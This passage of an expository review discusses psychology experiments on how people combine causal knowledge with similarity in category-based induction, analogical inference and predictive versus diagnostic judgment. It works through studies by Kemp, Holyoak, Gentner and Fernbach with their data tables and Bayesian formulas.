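- **Multiplying the probabilities** (distribution combination). The causal network gives a probability for every way of filling in the whole table, and so does the tree. The person multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a table is likely only if it is plausible on both counts.
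- **Joining the structures** (structure combination). This is the approach described above, in which the tree determines which animals share the hidden facts in the causal network.

For the duck with gene X, the three methods give these probabilities:

| Method | Duck has the enzyme | Goose has the gene | Goose has the enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with equal weights | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
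| Multiplying | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Joining | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Averaging leaves the goose's chance of having the enzyme at 0.50 because neither system alone provides any information about it. The duck's gene bears on the goose's enzyme through both the duck's enzyme and the goose's gene, and multiplying wrongly counts these as two separate pieces of evidence. Multiplying also raises the duck's chance of having the enzyme from 0.80 to 0.86 just because the table includes a goose, although nobody has learned anything about the goose.

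Kemp and colleagues give a simpler example of this double-counting. If 90% of animals have a property, the chance that a particular animal lacks it should be 0.1. Multiplying counts the 90% twice, once from the network and once from the tree, and gives about 0.01.

### Do people fill in the whole table?

The 2012 paper reports three experiments. The first two appear to use the same data as the 2006 paper, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence for those results.

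In the first experiment, 16 students at MIT imagined testing a mouse, a rat, a squirrel and a sheep for invented enzymes. They learned about three causal structures: a chain of three enzymes, two enzymes that could each produce a third, and two pairs of enzymes that worked together. For each structure, they studied 20 cards showing test results from unnamed mammals. On the cards for the chain, six of the seven animals with enzyme 1 also had enzyme 2, as did four of the 13 animals without enzyme 1. Students could therefore see that enzyme 1 sometimes failed to produce enzyme 2 and that enzyme 2 had other causes.

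The students then learned one test result and filled in the rest of the table with ratings from 0 to 100. When they knew only that the mouse had enzyme 1 in the chain, they rated the rat as more likely than the sheep to have enzymes 2 and 3. Averaging can't explain this, because it predicts equal ratings for the rat, the squirrel and the sheep. The other two structures produced similar results.

Multiplying correctly predicts that the rat is more likely than the sheep to have these enzymes. But it wrongly predicts that the rat, squirrel and sheep are all less likely to have enzyme 1 than enzymes 2 and 3, because it gives too much weight to how common each enzyme is. For this task, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.97 for joining, 0.94 for averaging and 0.69 for multiplying. Averaging had a high correlation even though it missed the most important pattern in the ratings, so we can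 learn little from this measure.

Joining fitted best overall, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.97 across six tasks. The evidence was less clear when students also learned that the rat lacked one of the enzymes, because the remaining differences between the models' predictions were small and one difference in people's ratings was slightly inconsistent with both joining and multiplying.

### Does similarity matter once the cause is known?

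Rehder suggested another explanation to Kemp and colleagues. People might use similarity only for animals they know nothing else about. In the first experiment, participants had no test results for the squirrel or the sheep, so they could rely only on similarity.

The second experiment tested this with 18 MIT students, one of whom Kemp and colleagues excluded for leaving pages blank. The students learned that all four animals had enzyme 1, which causes enzyme 2, but that the mouse lacked enzyme 2. They rated the rat as less likely than the sheep to have enzyme 2, as joining predicts. If they had used only causal knowledge, they would have given the same rating to all three animals other than the mouse. The ratings of 14 of the 17 students fitted joining better than the causal network alone.

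This result counts against Rehder's suggestion, but it isn't strong evidence that people combined the two kinds of knowledge, because similarity alone also predicts that the rat will lack an enzyme that the mouse lacks. On the two tasks of this kind, similarity alone had correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, and joining had correlations of 0.98 and 0.97. The tasks with only one known result are better evidence for combination, and this experiment repeated them with the same outcome.

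### Imagining an injection

The third experiment tested how people reason about what would have happened if something had been different. Thirty-two students at Carnegie Mellon University saw complete test results for two enzymes, where enzyme 1 causes enzyme 2. They then imagined that someone had injected the mouse with enzyme 1 earlier in the day, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the mouse would have been to test positive for enzyme 2. The table lists the four cases in order of the rating that joining predicts, from lowest to highest.

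| Mouse's results | Rat's and squirrel's results | Sheep's results |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme 1 only | Both enzymes | Both enzymes |
| Neither enzyme | Enzyme 1 only | Both enzymes |
| Neither enzyme | Both enzymes | Both enzymes |
| Enzyme 2 only | Enzyme 1 only | Both enzymes |

Joining computes its answer by holding the hidden facts about each animal fixed and setting the mouse's enzyme 1 to present. In the first row, the mouse already had enzyme 1 that produced nothing, so more of it shouldn't help. In the last row, the mouse had enzyme 2 anyway. The middle rows differ only in the other animals. If enzyme 1 produced enzyme 2 in the rat and the squirrel, it probably does so in the mouse too.

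People's average ratings followed this order. The middle rows differed significantly, although averaging and multiplying predict no difference between them. Seven students gave exactly the predicted order, and another 13 gave it with some ties.

The comparison isn't entirely even. The tree contains no causal links between properties, and Kemp and colleagues had to decide how the other two methods should handle an injection. They assumed the tree would predict no change in enzyme 2 after the injection. A simpler rule could also produce most of the order. Someone using it would trust the mouse's own results if they settle the question, and otherwise check whether the most similar animal with enzyme 1 has enzyme 2. This rule still combines causes with similarity, but doesn't require a network of hidden facts.

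Some students also had trouble reasoning about injections. In a warm-up question, the students learned that someone had injected the mouse with enzyme 2 and that it then tested positive. The injection explains the positive test, so the result is no evidence about the other animals. Eleven students gave the other animals equal ratings, but 12 gave higher ratings to the animals most like the mouse. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these 12 may have assumed that the injected enzyme had broken down before the test, so a positive result meant that the mouse also made its own.

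### How far does a causal law extend?

In these experiments, the instructions implied that the causal links held for mammals in general. In everyday life, people often see one thing affect another and have to judge which other things would behave the same way. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2021) studied this in *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?*, using animations in which a "magic" stone (the agent) touches an ordinary stone (the recipient) and changes its color or shape.

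Their model uses similarity to decide which causal law applies. It sorts pairs of stones into groups, and every pair in a group obeys the same law, such as "the recipient takes the agent's color". Simpler laws start out more likely. A new pair is more likely to join a group that is large and whose members look similar to it. Ignoring appearance, if the model has already sorted $N$ pairs and a group contains $n$ of them, the next pair joins that group with probability

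$$\frac{n}{N+\alpha}$$

and starts a new group with probability $\alpha/(N+\alpha)$. A new group gets its own law, which the model chooses without any evidence from the earlier pairs.

In the first experiment, 120 people each watched one animation and then, without feedback, predicted the result for 15 new pairs by choosing from nine possible stones. Some began with pairs similar to the one they had seen, and others with very different pairs. People who began with similar pairs agreed more with one another. Their average agreement score was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the others, on a scale from 0 (answers evenly spread) to 1 (everyone gave the same answer).

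Zhao and colleagues explain this by assuming that people treat their own guesses as evidence. The version of the model with this assumption fitted best, with $\alpha = 0.38$. If we again ignore appearance, the first new pair joins the original group with probability 1/1.38, or 0.72. If it does, the next pair joins that group with probability 2/2.38, or 0.84. But if the first new pair looks so different that it starts its own group, the next pair joins the original group with probability only 1/2.38, or 0.42. People who begin with unfamiliar stones may therefore abandon the law they saw and not return to it, even when later stones look like the original ones.

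The fit supports this account only modestly. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, the model scored 5,494 with memory of its guesses and 5,518 without it. A model with one law for all stones scored 5,529, and random guessing scored 7,910. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the preference for simple laws.

The second experiment tested whether people connect a law more closely with the agent or with the recipient. Each of the 102 people in the analysis watched six animations. Some saw the same agent change six recipients, and others saw six agents change the same recipient. The result always depended on both stones. For example, the recipient became one shade darker and took a shape with one more side than the agent's.

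People who saw only one agent agreed slightly more in their predictions (0.89 compared with 0.85), and very few of them described a law that applied only to certain stones. Almost half of those who saw several agents described such a law, for example one that applied only when the agent was darker. People therefore seem to expect different agents to have different powers, but one agent to affect different recipients in the same way. However, the agents never changed in the animations, which may have made them look more powerful.

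In this experiment, the model with groups fitted much better than the one with a single law (6,942 compared with 7,417, where lower is better). It fitted best when it grouped pairs by their agents alone. But that fit used a setting that made the model almost ignore how similar the stones were. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to large differences between participants. People's own descriptions are therefore better evidence for the asymmetry than the fitted model is.

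### Can both sides of the dispute be right?

The joined model can explain why similarity had so little effect in Rehder's third experiment, where students knew whether the second ant had the cause. If gene X always produced enzyme Y and the enzyme had no other source, every bird with the gene would have the enzyme, however little it resembled the duck. Kemp and colleagues conclude that people should use similarity only when it gives them information about unobserved causes of the property.

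Rehder's explanations stated only that one feature caused the new property, so students may have assumed that the cause nearly always worked. The students in the enzyme experiments had seen the exceptions on the cards. Stephens, Navarro and colleagues (2010) tested whether this difference matters by teaching people about invented alien animals whose features had strong, weak or no causal links. As they expected, the strength of the links affected how much people relied on causes and on similarity.

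Similarity may also have been more informative in the enzyme experiments than in Rehder's. A mouse and a rat share a long evolutionary history, so they probably share much of their hidden biology. Rehder's ants all belonged to one species, and a student who learned that two of them had thick blood had little reason to think iron sulfate would affect their venom in the same way.

The strength of the links can't explain why Rehder's first group split in half, because all 30 students read the same kind of explanation. Kemp and colleagues accept that their model doesn't predict two opposite strategies in one task. They point out that their participants answered practice questions about both causes and similarity, so they were probably thinking about both. Rehder's students had no such practice and may have used whichever came to mind first if it seemed good enough. If people also treat their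 earlier answers as evidence, as Zhao and colleagues propose, a student who started with one strategy might have kept it for all 32 questions about a category. No experiment described here tests that possibility.

The individual results are also closer together than the averages suggest. Kemp and colleagues found that a model combining causes and similarity fitted best for 10 of 16 people in the first experiment and 9 of 17 in the second. The other 14 were best fitted by a model that used only causes or only similarity, even after practicing with both.

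## Do analogies also depend on causal models?

Archaeologists at Neolithic sites in Greece have found clay female legs that people made in pairs and later broke apart. In feudal China, a master and his vassal sometimes broke a piece of jade in two to mark a contract, and each kept half so that they could match the pieces later. The clay legs may therefore have identified the parties to an agreement too. Holyoak, Lee and Lu (2010), in *Analogical and Category-Based Inference*, use this as an example of an analogical argument, which goes from a known case (the source) to a less familiar one (the target). The argument works even though a clay leg doesn't look much like a piece of jade, because both are paired objects that someone broke apart, and the jade's purpose explains why people broke it.

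### Matching relations

According to Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), people compare two cases by matching the relations within them. When they compare the solar system to an atom, the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. People prefer matches in which further relations connect the individual ones, as when the planet revolves around the sun because the sun is more massive and attracts it. They then carry over relations that are missing from the second case. If they know that the planet revolves around the sun, they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus. The inference is stronger when the overall match is better.

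Lance Rips pointed out in 1990 that this account seems to leave out what "cause" means. Replacing "cause" with "and" in the description of the solar system would keep its form but give much less reason to expect anything about electrons. Mary Lassaline (1996) found evidence that the meaning matters. Holyoak and colleagues report that in her study, a causal relation supported inferences more strongly than a noncausal relation of the same form.

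Lassaline also found that sharing a cause strengthens an inference about its effect. *Inference processes in causal analogies* (Colhoun and Gentner, 2009) reports that the inference was stronger when the two animals shared more such causes. But sharing more causes also makes the animals more alike, so this result fits both a theory based on matching and one based on causal models.

### Less similar but more convincing

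Hee Seung Lee and Keith Holyoak (2008) separated similarity from the strength of an inference by using a preventive cause, which tends to stop an effect from happening. Myers and Gentner (2017) quote an example from that study in *Analogical Inferences in Causal Systems*. Animal A's oil glands are blocked. It also has a weak immune system, muscular forearms and skin that is dry and flaky. The skin and the forearms each tend to cause the blocked glands, while the weak immune system tends to prevent them. Animal B shares some of these features, but participants weren't told whether its oil glands are blocked. They either rated how similar the animals were or judged how likely Animal B was to have blocked glands.

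Colhoun and Gentner repeated the experiment with 70 students and found the same order of ratings as Lee and Holyoak:

| Causes present in Animal B | Similarity to Animal A | Likelihood of the effect (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Two that produce the effect, one that prevents it | 7.5 | 74.4 |
| Two that produce it | 6.4 | 89.4 |
| One that produces it, one that prevents it | 5.0 | 46.1 |

Removing the preventive cause, a weak immune system, from Animal B made it less like Animal A but strengthened the inference by 15 points. If strength always rose with similarity, removing a shared feature could never strengthen an inference. A similarity theorist could give the weak immune system a negative weight, but the only reason to do so is that it prevents blocked glands.

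Lee and Holyoak also found that people used causal models to make predictions when the source and target of an analogy came from different fields and the causes were relations between objects, such as one liquid being colder than another.

### Learning from a single example

Holyoak and colleagues propose that people reason by analogy in four steps. They learn a causal model of the source, match its parts to parts of the target, carry over the causal links and their strengths, and use the resulting model to draw conclusions about the target.

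Suppose a source animal has one cause that produces blocked glands with power $g$ and one that prevents them with power $p$. If there are no other causes, the glands become blocked when the first cause works and the second fails, which has probability $g(1-p)$. The theory assumes that every value of $g$ and $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, so each averages 0.5.

If the source animal has blocked glands, high values of $g$ and low values of $p$ become more likely. By Bayes' rule, the new probability density is

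$$f(g,p) = \frac{g(1-p)}{\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 g(1-p)\,dg\,dp} = 4g(1-p)$$

The average of $g$ rises to 2/3 and the average of $p$ falls to 1/3. The probability of blocked glands is therefore 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44, for a target animal with both causes, and 0.67 for one without the preventive cause. If the source animal has healthy glands, the density is instead proportional to $1 - g(1-p)$, which gives the last row below.

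| Known about the source's glands | Target has both causes | Target has only the cause that produces the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blocked | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Healthy | 0.19 | 0.44 |

Rehder's equation for explained properties requires a single known value for each causal power. One animal isn't enough to estimate that value, because the usual method compares at least one case that has the cause with one that lacks it. The Bayesian theory uses the whole range of possible values instead. When the powers are known precisely, the two theories make almost identical predictions. In an experiment by Rehder, for example, students judged a new feature to be more common when a known feature caused it strongly rather than weakly. The pattern reversed when the new feature was the cause, since a weaker cause must be present more often to produce the same number of effects. The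 Bayesian theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.996 with the four average ratings.

### Predicting effects and identifying causes

In their first experiment, Holyoak and colleagues told 40 students about invented animals called trovids. The first trovid had three mutations, two that tended to produce dry flaky skin and one that tended to prevent it. Half the students learned that this trovid had flaky skin, and the others learned that it didn't. All the students then estimated how many of 100 trovids like a second one would have flaky skin.

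In the second experiment, 20 other students learned that both trovids had flaky skin, but nobody knew whether one of the two mutations that produce it had occurred in the second trovid. The students estimated in how many of 100 such animals this mutation had occurred and produced the flaky skin. This is called an attribution question.

The last column shows the predictions of the theory's equations, which include a background cause that is always present. None of the numbers in the equations were fitted to the students' answers.

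| Question | Other mutations in the second trovid | Students | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have flaky skin? (The first trovid does.) | Two producing, one preventing | 73.6 | 60 |
| | Two producing | 95.2 | 90 |
| | One producing, one preventing | 28.5 | 52 |
| Does it have flaky skin? (The first trovid doesn't.) | Two producing, one preventing | 19.2 | 31 |
| | Two producing | 92.1 | 86 |
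| | One producing, one preventing | 17.8 | 26 |
| Did the unknown mutation produce its flaky skin? | One producing, one preventing | 74.4 | 61 |
| | One producing | 45.4 | 43 |
| | One preventing | 80.1 | 63 |

The correlation across the nine averages was 0.93. The theory predicts the correct order for each question, but some of its numbers are far off. For example, when the first trovid had flaky skin, removing one producing mutation lowered students' estimates by 45 points, while the theory predicts a fall of only 8.

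The outcome in the first trovid mattered most when the second also had all three mutations. Students who knew that the first trovid had flaky skin gave an average estimate of 73.6, compared with 19.2 for those who knew it didn't. The two trovids shared all three mutations in both cases, so students must have used the outcome to judge how strong the mutations were.

Removing the preventing mutation had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. It made flaky skin seem more likely, but it made the unknown mutation seem less likely to be responsible. The theory explains the second effect with the formula

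$$\Pr(\text{mutation occurred and produced the effect} \mid \text{effect}) = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{causal power}}{\Pr(\text{effect})}$$

The estimated causal power is 0.52. The base rate is how common such mutations seem to be. If the second trovid has the other producing mutation but not the preventing one, four of the five mutations that students know about are present, and the theory's estimate of the base rate is 5/7. Flaky skin then has a probability of 0.86, so the answer is 5/7 × 0.52 / 0.86 = 0.43. If the second trovid has only the preventing mutation, the base rate is the same but the probability of flaky skin falls to 0.59. The answer rises to 0.63 because flaky skin would be harder to explain without the unknown mutation.

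These predictions partly depend on the assumption that the preventing mutation blocks the known causes but not the unknown one. Without that assumption, the three predictions for the attribution question would be 51, 43 and 53. The order is the same, but the differences are smaller, and the gap between 51 and 43 comes only from the higher base rate when more mutations are present.

### When people match the cases differently

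The third experiment asked an attribution question about a more distant analogy. Students read how three liquids turn into a solid, depending on relations such as which one is colder, and then applied this to three stars that had fused. The averages were in the predicted order, but the differences weren't significant. When Holyoak and colleagues grouped students with similar answers, they found 17 whose answers fit the theory and 14 whose answers showed the opposite pattern.

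Holyoak and colleagues suggest that these 14 students treated the unknown cause as an effect and reasoned forward to it. The theory roughly fits their answers if the arrow is reversed, and some students described their reasoning this way. But the researchers proposed the reversal after seeing the data, and the theory has to fit only three averages per group, so the experiment supports it only weakly.

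The fourth experiment, also reported in *Causal Models Interact with Structure Mapping to Guide Analogical Inference* (Lee and Holyoak, 2010), tested whether a preventive cause could make its effect seem more likely. Forty-five students read about two types of a liver disease in rats. In each type, a hormone and an enzyme both tended to cause the disease. An antibody blocked whichever one had triggered it, which was the enzyme in one type and the hormone in the other. The students then estimated the chance that human patients had each type.

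Some patients' reports included the exact substances, such as "hormone A", which identified the type. Others included only "a hormone" and "an enzyme", so students could identify the type only if the report also included what had triggered an antibody. The table shows the average estimates for the correct type, with the theory's predictions in brackets. If a report didn't have enough information to identify the type, either one could count as correct.

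| Patient's report | Antibody present | No antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Names the exact substances | 73.6 (81) | 92.4 (88) |
| Doesn't name them | 67.2 (81) | 41.3 (44) |

The students didn't learn how often each cause produced the disease, so each cause has an average power of 0.5. With a hormone, an enzyme and a background cause, the probability of the disease is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. If the patient is equally likely to have either type of the disease, the probability of each type is half that, or about 0.44. The antibody slightly lowers the chance of the disease, but it matters more because it shows which type to use as the source. Twelve of the 45 students failed to match the cases correctly when the match depended on the antibody, but the results were similar without these students.

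### Can structure mapping explain the results?

Colhoun and Gentner reply that an analogy supports many inferences, and that Lee and Holyoak measured only one. Students read a list of statements about the target, such as "this feature tends to prevent blocked glands", and chose the ones they thought were probably true. They chose 81% of the statements for the most similar target, 54% for the next and 41% for the least similar. The total number of inferences therefore increased with similarity.

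But the original result remains. In the same study, students inferred the effect itself in 86% of cases without the preventive cause and 65% with it. The totals differ partly because few students accepted a statement about what a preventive feature does when the animal lacked that feature. Someone who wants to know whether an animal has blocked glands needs an answer about the glands rather than an average over all the statements.

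Colhoun and Gentner's other reply is more convincing. They agree that people build a causal model of the target, but argue that structure mapping only supplies the causal links and that ordinary causal reasoning then predicts the effect. They found no significant difference between students who learned the causal links from the source, from the target or from a single animal with no analogy. But learning that the effect had occurred in the source raised the average rating for a target with one producing and one preventing cause from about 40 to 66, much as in the calculation above. Holyoak and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between their theory's predictions and the study's 12 average ratings.

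To show that the two stages could work separately, Colhoun and Gentner used a computer program to match the animals and then calculated the share of causal links that favor the effect. If every link counts equally, two producing causes and one preventing cause give 2/3, two producing causes give 1, and one of each gives 1/2. These values are close to the students' ratings of 74, 89 and 46. But the rule leaves out what happened in the source, so it can't explain why the estimates in the trovid experiment fell from 73.6 to 19.2. Colhoun and Gentner accept that people may use a more complex rule.

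Myers and Gentner explain the influence of the source's outcome by the relations people infer between its causes. If one cause produces an effect despite two preventive causes, people can infer that the producing cause is stronger than both, and apply this comparison to the target. They tested the idea with 32 students, using targets that had one producing and one preventive cause. The average rating was 62 when the source had one producing and two preventive causes, and 47 when it had two producing causes and one preventive cause.

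Myers and Gentner argue that people would have no reason to rate these differently if they carried over probabilities. But Myers and Gentner considered only the probability of the effect given a whole set of causes, whereas the Bayesian theory estimates the power of each cause separately. Its equations predict ratings of 54 and 52, which are in the right order but much closer together than the students' ratings.

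In a second experiment, the source always had one producing cause and two preventive causes. The average rating was 62 when the target's preventive cause was one of those two, and 49 when it was new. Myers and Gentner say this rules out the idea that people simply learned that the producing cause was very strong. But under the Bayesian theory, the familiar preventive causes should also be judged weaker, because they failed to stop the effect. If students understood that the new feature was preventive, the theory's equations predict ratings of 54 and 41, almost exactly the observed difference.

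So structure mapping can explain these results if causal reasoning follows the mapping, and both accounts then use a causal model to predict the effect. Increasing the number of examples could help show whether people carry over estimated strengths or only comparisons between causes. In the simple calculation with two causes, a target with both causes has a 0.44 chance of the effect if one source animal had the effect, and a 0.91 chance if 20 such animals all had it. Which cause is stronger is the same in both cases.

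## Is it easier to reason from cause to effect than back again?

People make a predictive judgment when they estimate how likely an effect is given its cause, and a diagnostic judgment when they estimate how likely a particular cause is given its effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1982) suggested that people find prediction more natural and therefore overestimate how likely the effect is. Their participants thought a daughter was more likely to have blue eyes if her mother did than a mother was to have blue eyes if her daughter did. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the two probabilities should be equal, because blue eyes are equally common in both generations.

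A similar idea in Medin and colleagues' relevance theory explains why students preferred arguments from prey to predator. But people could find prediction easier than diagnosis without overestimating how likely an effect is, and in later experiments their predictions were often too low.

### When should the two judgments differ?

Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, calculated both judgments from three numbers: the probability that the cause is present before anyone knows about the effect ($P_c$), its causal power ($W_c$), and the strength of alternative causes ($W_a$), which is the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. The predictive judgment $C$ follows from the noisy-or rule:

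$$C = W_c + W_a - W_c W_a$$

The diagnostic judgment $D$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$D = 1 - \frac{(1-P_c)\,W_a}{P_c W_c + W_a - P_c W_c W_a}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability that the effect occurs without the cause, and the bottom is the overall probability of the effect.

One of their examples is about sweet apples and sweet apple pies. Suppose that half of all pies contain sweet apples, that sweet apples make a pie sweet with probability 0.6, and that other things, such as added sugar, do so with probability 0.3. Of 100 pies, 50 contain sweet apples and 36 of those are sweet. Another 15 are sweet without sweet apples. A pie with sweet apples is therefore sweet with probability 36/50, or 0.72, and a sweet pie contains sweet apples with probability 36/51, or about 0.71. If fewer bakers add sugar, the two judgments move in opposite directions:

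| Strength of alternatives | Predictive judgment | Diagnostic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

As with predators and prey, the predictive judgment should be higher only if the effect is more common than the cause. With the stronger alternatives, 51% of pies are sweet and 50% contain sweet apples, so the judgments are nearly equal. Fernbach and Darlow point out that the students who preferred arguments from prey to predator may therefore have been right, if they thought the predators could get the property in many other ways.

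### Forty arguments about causes

Fernbach and Darlow tested the model with 180 people, most of them recruited online. They used 20 cause-effect pairs and, for each pair, chose one property that the effect could easily get from another source and one that it probably couldn't. For example, a newborn can get dark skin from its father, but a drug addiction almost always comes from its mother. A fish stew can be salty because of the cook, but a high mercury level probably comes from the water where the fish lived.

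For each of the 40 arguments, Fernbach and Darlow asked people for both judgments and for the model's three numbers, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person answered only one of the five questions about a property, so that their answers wouldn't influence one another. The researchers then used the three numbers to calculate what the two judgments should be.

| | Strong alternatives | Weak alternatives |
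|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic judgments | 58.5 | 81.7 |
| Model's diagnostic judgments | 61 | 79 |
| Predictive judgments | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Model's predictive judgments | 85 | 77 |

People's diagnostic judgments were close to the model's, with a correlation of 0.80 across the 40 arguments. Their predictive judgments were too low, averaging a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.81 for the model. These predictive judgments were about the same as people's ratings of causal power, as if people had considered only how likely a mother was to pass on her addiction. They had almost no correlation with the strength of alternative causes (0.04).

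The averages in the table are weaker evidence that people ignored alternatives. Predictive judgments were about 6 points higher when the alternatives were strong. That difference was not significant, but the model predicts a difference of only 8 points, so a comparison of 20 pairs could easily have missed a real effect.

People might also have misread the question. Someone who reads "How likely is it that her baby is drug-addicted?" may think it asks how likely the mother is to cause the addiction. In a follow-up, Fernbach and Darlow mentioned an alternative cause before asking about the effect and about causal power. If people thought both questions asked the same thing, mentioning another cause should have changed both answers in the same way. Instead, their predictions rose while ratings of causal power stayed the same. Fernbach and Darlow found the same neglect of alternative causes when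 each person answered all the questions.

### What if there are no other causes?

A more direct test is to tell people that no alternative causes are present. This should make the effect seem less likely when people predict it from the cause, because it can now occur in only one way. It should make the cause seem more likely when people infer it from the effect, because nothing else can explain the effect. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010) used this method in three experiments, reported in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*.

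In one of the three experiments, 265 mental health practitioners answered a question about a patient. Some estimated how likely a woman with depression was to be lethargic, and others how likely a lethargic woman was to have depression. The next day they answered again, knowing that the patient had no other condition that could cause lethargy. In the other two experiments, students answered questions about people's goals and actions, and about properties that pass from a cause to an effect.

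| Participants and topic | Prediction: ordinary question | Prediction: no alternatives | Diagnosis: ordinary question | Diagnosis: no alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners, depression (1–10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals and actions (0–100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| Students, passing on properties (0–100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

Ruling out other causes raised ratings for diagnoses in all three experiments but made no significant difference to those for predictions. The practitioners always answered the ordinary question first, so the order could have affected their ratings. The students' ratings avoid this problem because different students answered the two versions.

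These experiments relied on what people already believed, so someone might have ignored alternatives only because none came to mind. In *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, Philip Fernbach and Bob Rehder tested this with invented categories, including the Kehoe Ants from Rehder's earlier experiments and a type of star called a Myastar. Ninety-six students learned, for example, that high density causes a star to have many planets. They also learned how often each effect occurs without that cause, such as how often a star of normal or low density has many planets. The rate was 25% for some features and 75% for others. Students could look at a diagram of the causes while answering.

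For students who learned that the main cause had a power of 0.4, the probability of the effect given the cause should have been 0.4 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.55 with weak alternatives and 0.4 + 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.85 with strong ones. Their ratings were no higher with strong alternatives, nor were those of students who learned a power of 0.8. The students understood the information about alternatives, because they used it correctly when the main cause was absent, rating the effect 8.2 with strong alternatives and 4.4 with weak ones on a scale from 0 to 20. They also gave lower diagnostic ratings when the alternatives were strong (13.9 compared with 15.1).

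However, this experiment doesn't show that people's predictions are too low. When the main cause had a power of 0.4, students rated the effect 13.4 out of 20 on average. That is well above 0.4 if we read the slider as a probability, although its ends were labeled only as being sure that the feature was absent or present. The students ignored how strong the alternatives were, but they may still have allowed for other causes in a general way.

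### When weak evidence backfires

If people consider only the cause they have just read about, learning that a weak cause is present can make an effect seem less likely than it did before. Suppose a cause has a prior probability of 0.5 and a power of 0.3, and that the alternative causes have a strength of 0.5. The effect then has an initial probability of 0.575. Learning that the cause is present should raise this to 0.65, but someone who forgets the alternatives will say 0.3. Their estimate will fall when it should rise whenever the cause's power is lower than the effect's initial probability.

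Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported five experiments in 2011 showing that weak evidence for an outcome can make people think it less likely, which they called the weak-evidence effect. In an example from Brown University (2011), where they worked, people judged whether at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who read about a bill offering a $250 tax credit for buying one thought this was less likely than those who hadn't read about it did. Other people, who saw only the information about the tax credit, rated it as evidence in favor.

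The effect also influenced bets. *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment with 98 people about a month before the 2010 US congressional elections. Some read only that elections for the House of Representatives were coming up. Others also read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race there. Everyone then chose between $10 for certain and $30 if the Republicans won control of the House. The bet has a higher expected value for anyone who thinks the Republicans' chances are better than one in three. People who read about the endorsement were less likely to take the bet.

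Neglect of alternatives can explain this, because one endorsement isn't enough for a party to win the House. People who read nothing about the endorsement may have thought of the economy or the president's popularity instead. But people who read about it probably kept some other reasons in mind too, since anyone who considered only the endorsement would give the Republicans almost no chance.

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman tested a simpler explanation in one of their experiments and rejected it. The explanation is that people usually offer the best evidence they have, so if that evidence is weak, there is probably nothing stronger. Readers discussing the finding in the online post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* raised this as an objection.

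Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found that people can reason from effect back to cause in at least one situation. They asked participants to judge whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks, and would win if the participant said yes, showed the participant one of them. If the contestant always shows the longest stick and it is 6 inches long, none of the others is longer than 6 inches, and the average is probably below 5.

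Before judging, participants said which stick they expected a contestant to show. Of the 723 people in the analysis, 485 expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral, compared with 50.1 among the other 238.

The stick experiment didn't require people to think about causes, so weak evidence can backfire even when people don't neglect alternatives. Barnett and colleagues accept that both explanations can produce the basic effect. In the election experiment, no contestant was trying to win an argument, but participants could still have wondered why the researchers mentioned such a minor endorsement. The weak-evidence effect is therefore less convincing evidence of neglect than the experiments in which students knew how strong the alternatives were.

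### Arguments that begin with "if"

Psychologists have found a similar difference between causes and effects in deductive reasoning. Denise Cummins (1995) studied two forms of argument that start from a conditional, such as "If Mary jumped into a swimming pool, then she got wet." In modus ponens, the second premise is that Mary jumped in, and the conclusion is that she got wet. In affirming the consequent, the second premise is that she got wet, and the conclusion is that she jumped in. Whatever the argument is about, modus ponens is logically valid and affirming the consequent is not.

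People's ratings nevertheless depended on the topic. They accepted modus ponens less readily when they could think of many disabling conditions (things that stop a cause from working). Fertilizer often fails to make plants grow quickly, for instance, but people who jump into a pool almost always get wet. They accepted affirming the consequent less readily when the effect had many alternative causes. A gun rarely fires unless someone pulls the trigger, but there are many ways to get wet.

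Fernbach and Darlow (2010), in *Causal Conditional Reasoning and Conditional Likelihood*, proposed that people treat these arguments as predictive and diagnostic judgments. If so, the number of alternative causes should matter less than how common and strong they are. Cummins's participants were more willing to infer from a car slowing down that someone had braked than to infer from a campfire going out that someone had poured water on it. The average ratings were 1.00 and −0.08 on a scale from −3 to 3. Both effects have many possible causes, but braking is by far the most common reason for a car to slow down.

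To test the proposal, Fernbach and Darlow asked 38 students to estimate the model's three numbers for each of Cummins's 16 conditionals, and asked another 95 to make predictive and diagnostic judgments. The diagnostic formula's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the students' diagnostic judgments and at 0.87 with Cummins's ratings for affirming the consequent. Adding a count of alternatives to the formula's predictions didn't improve the fit.

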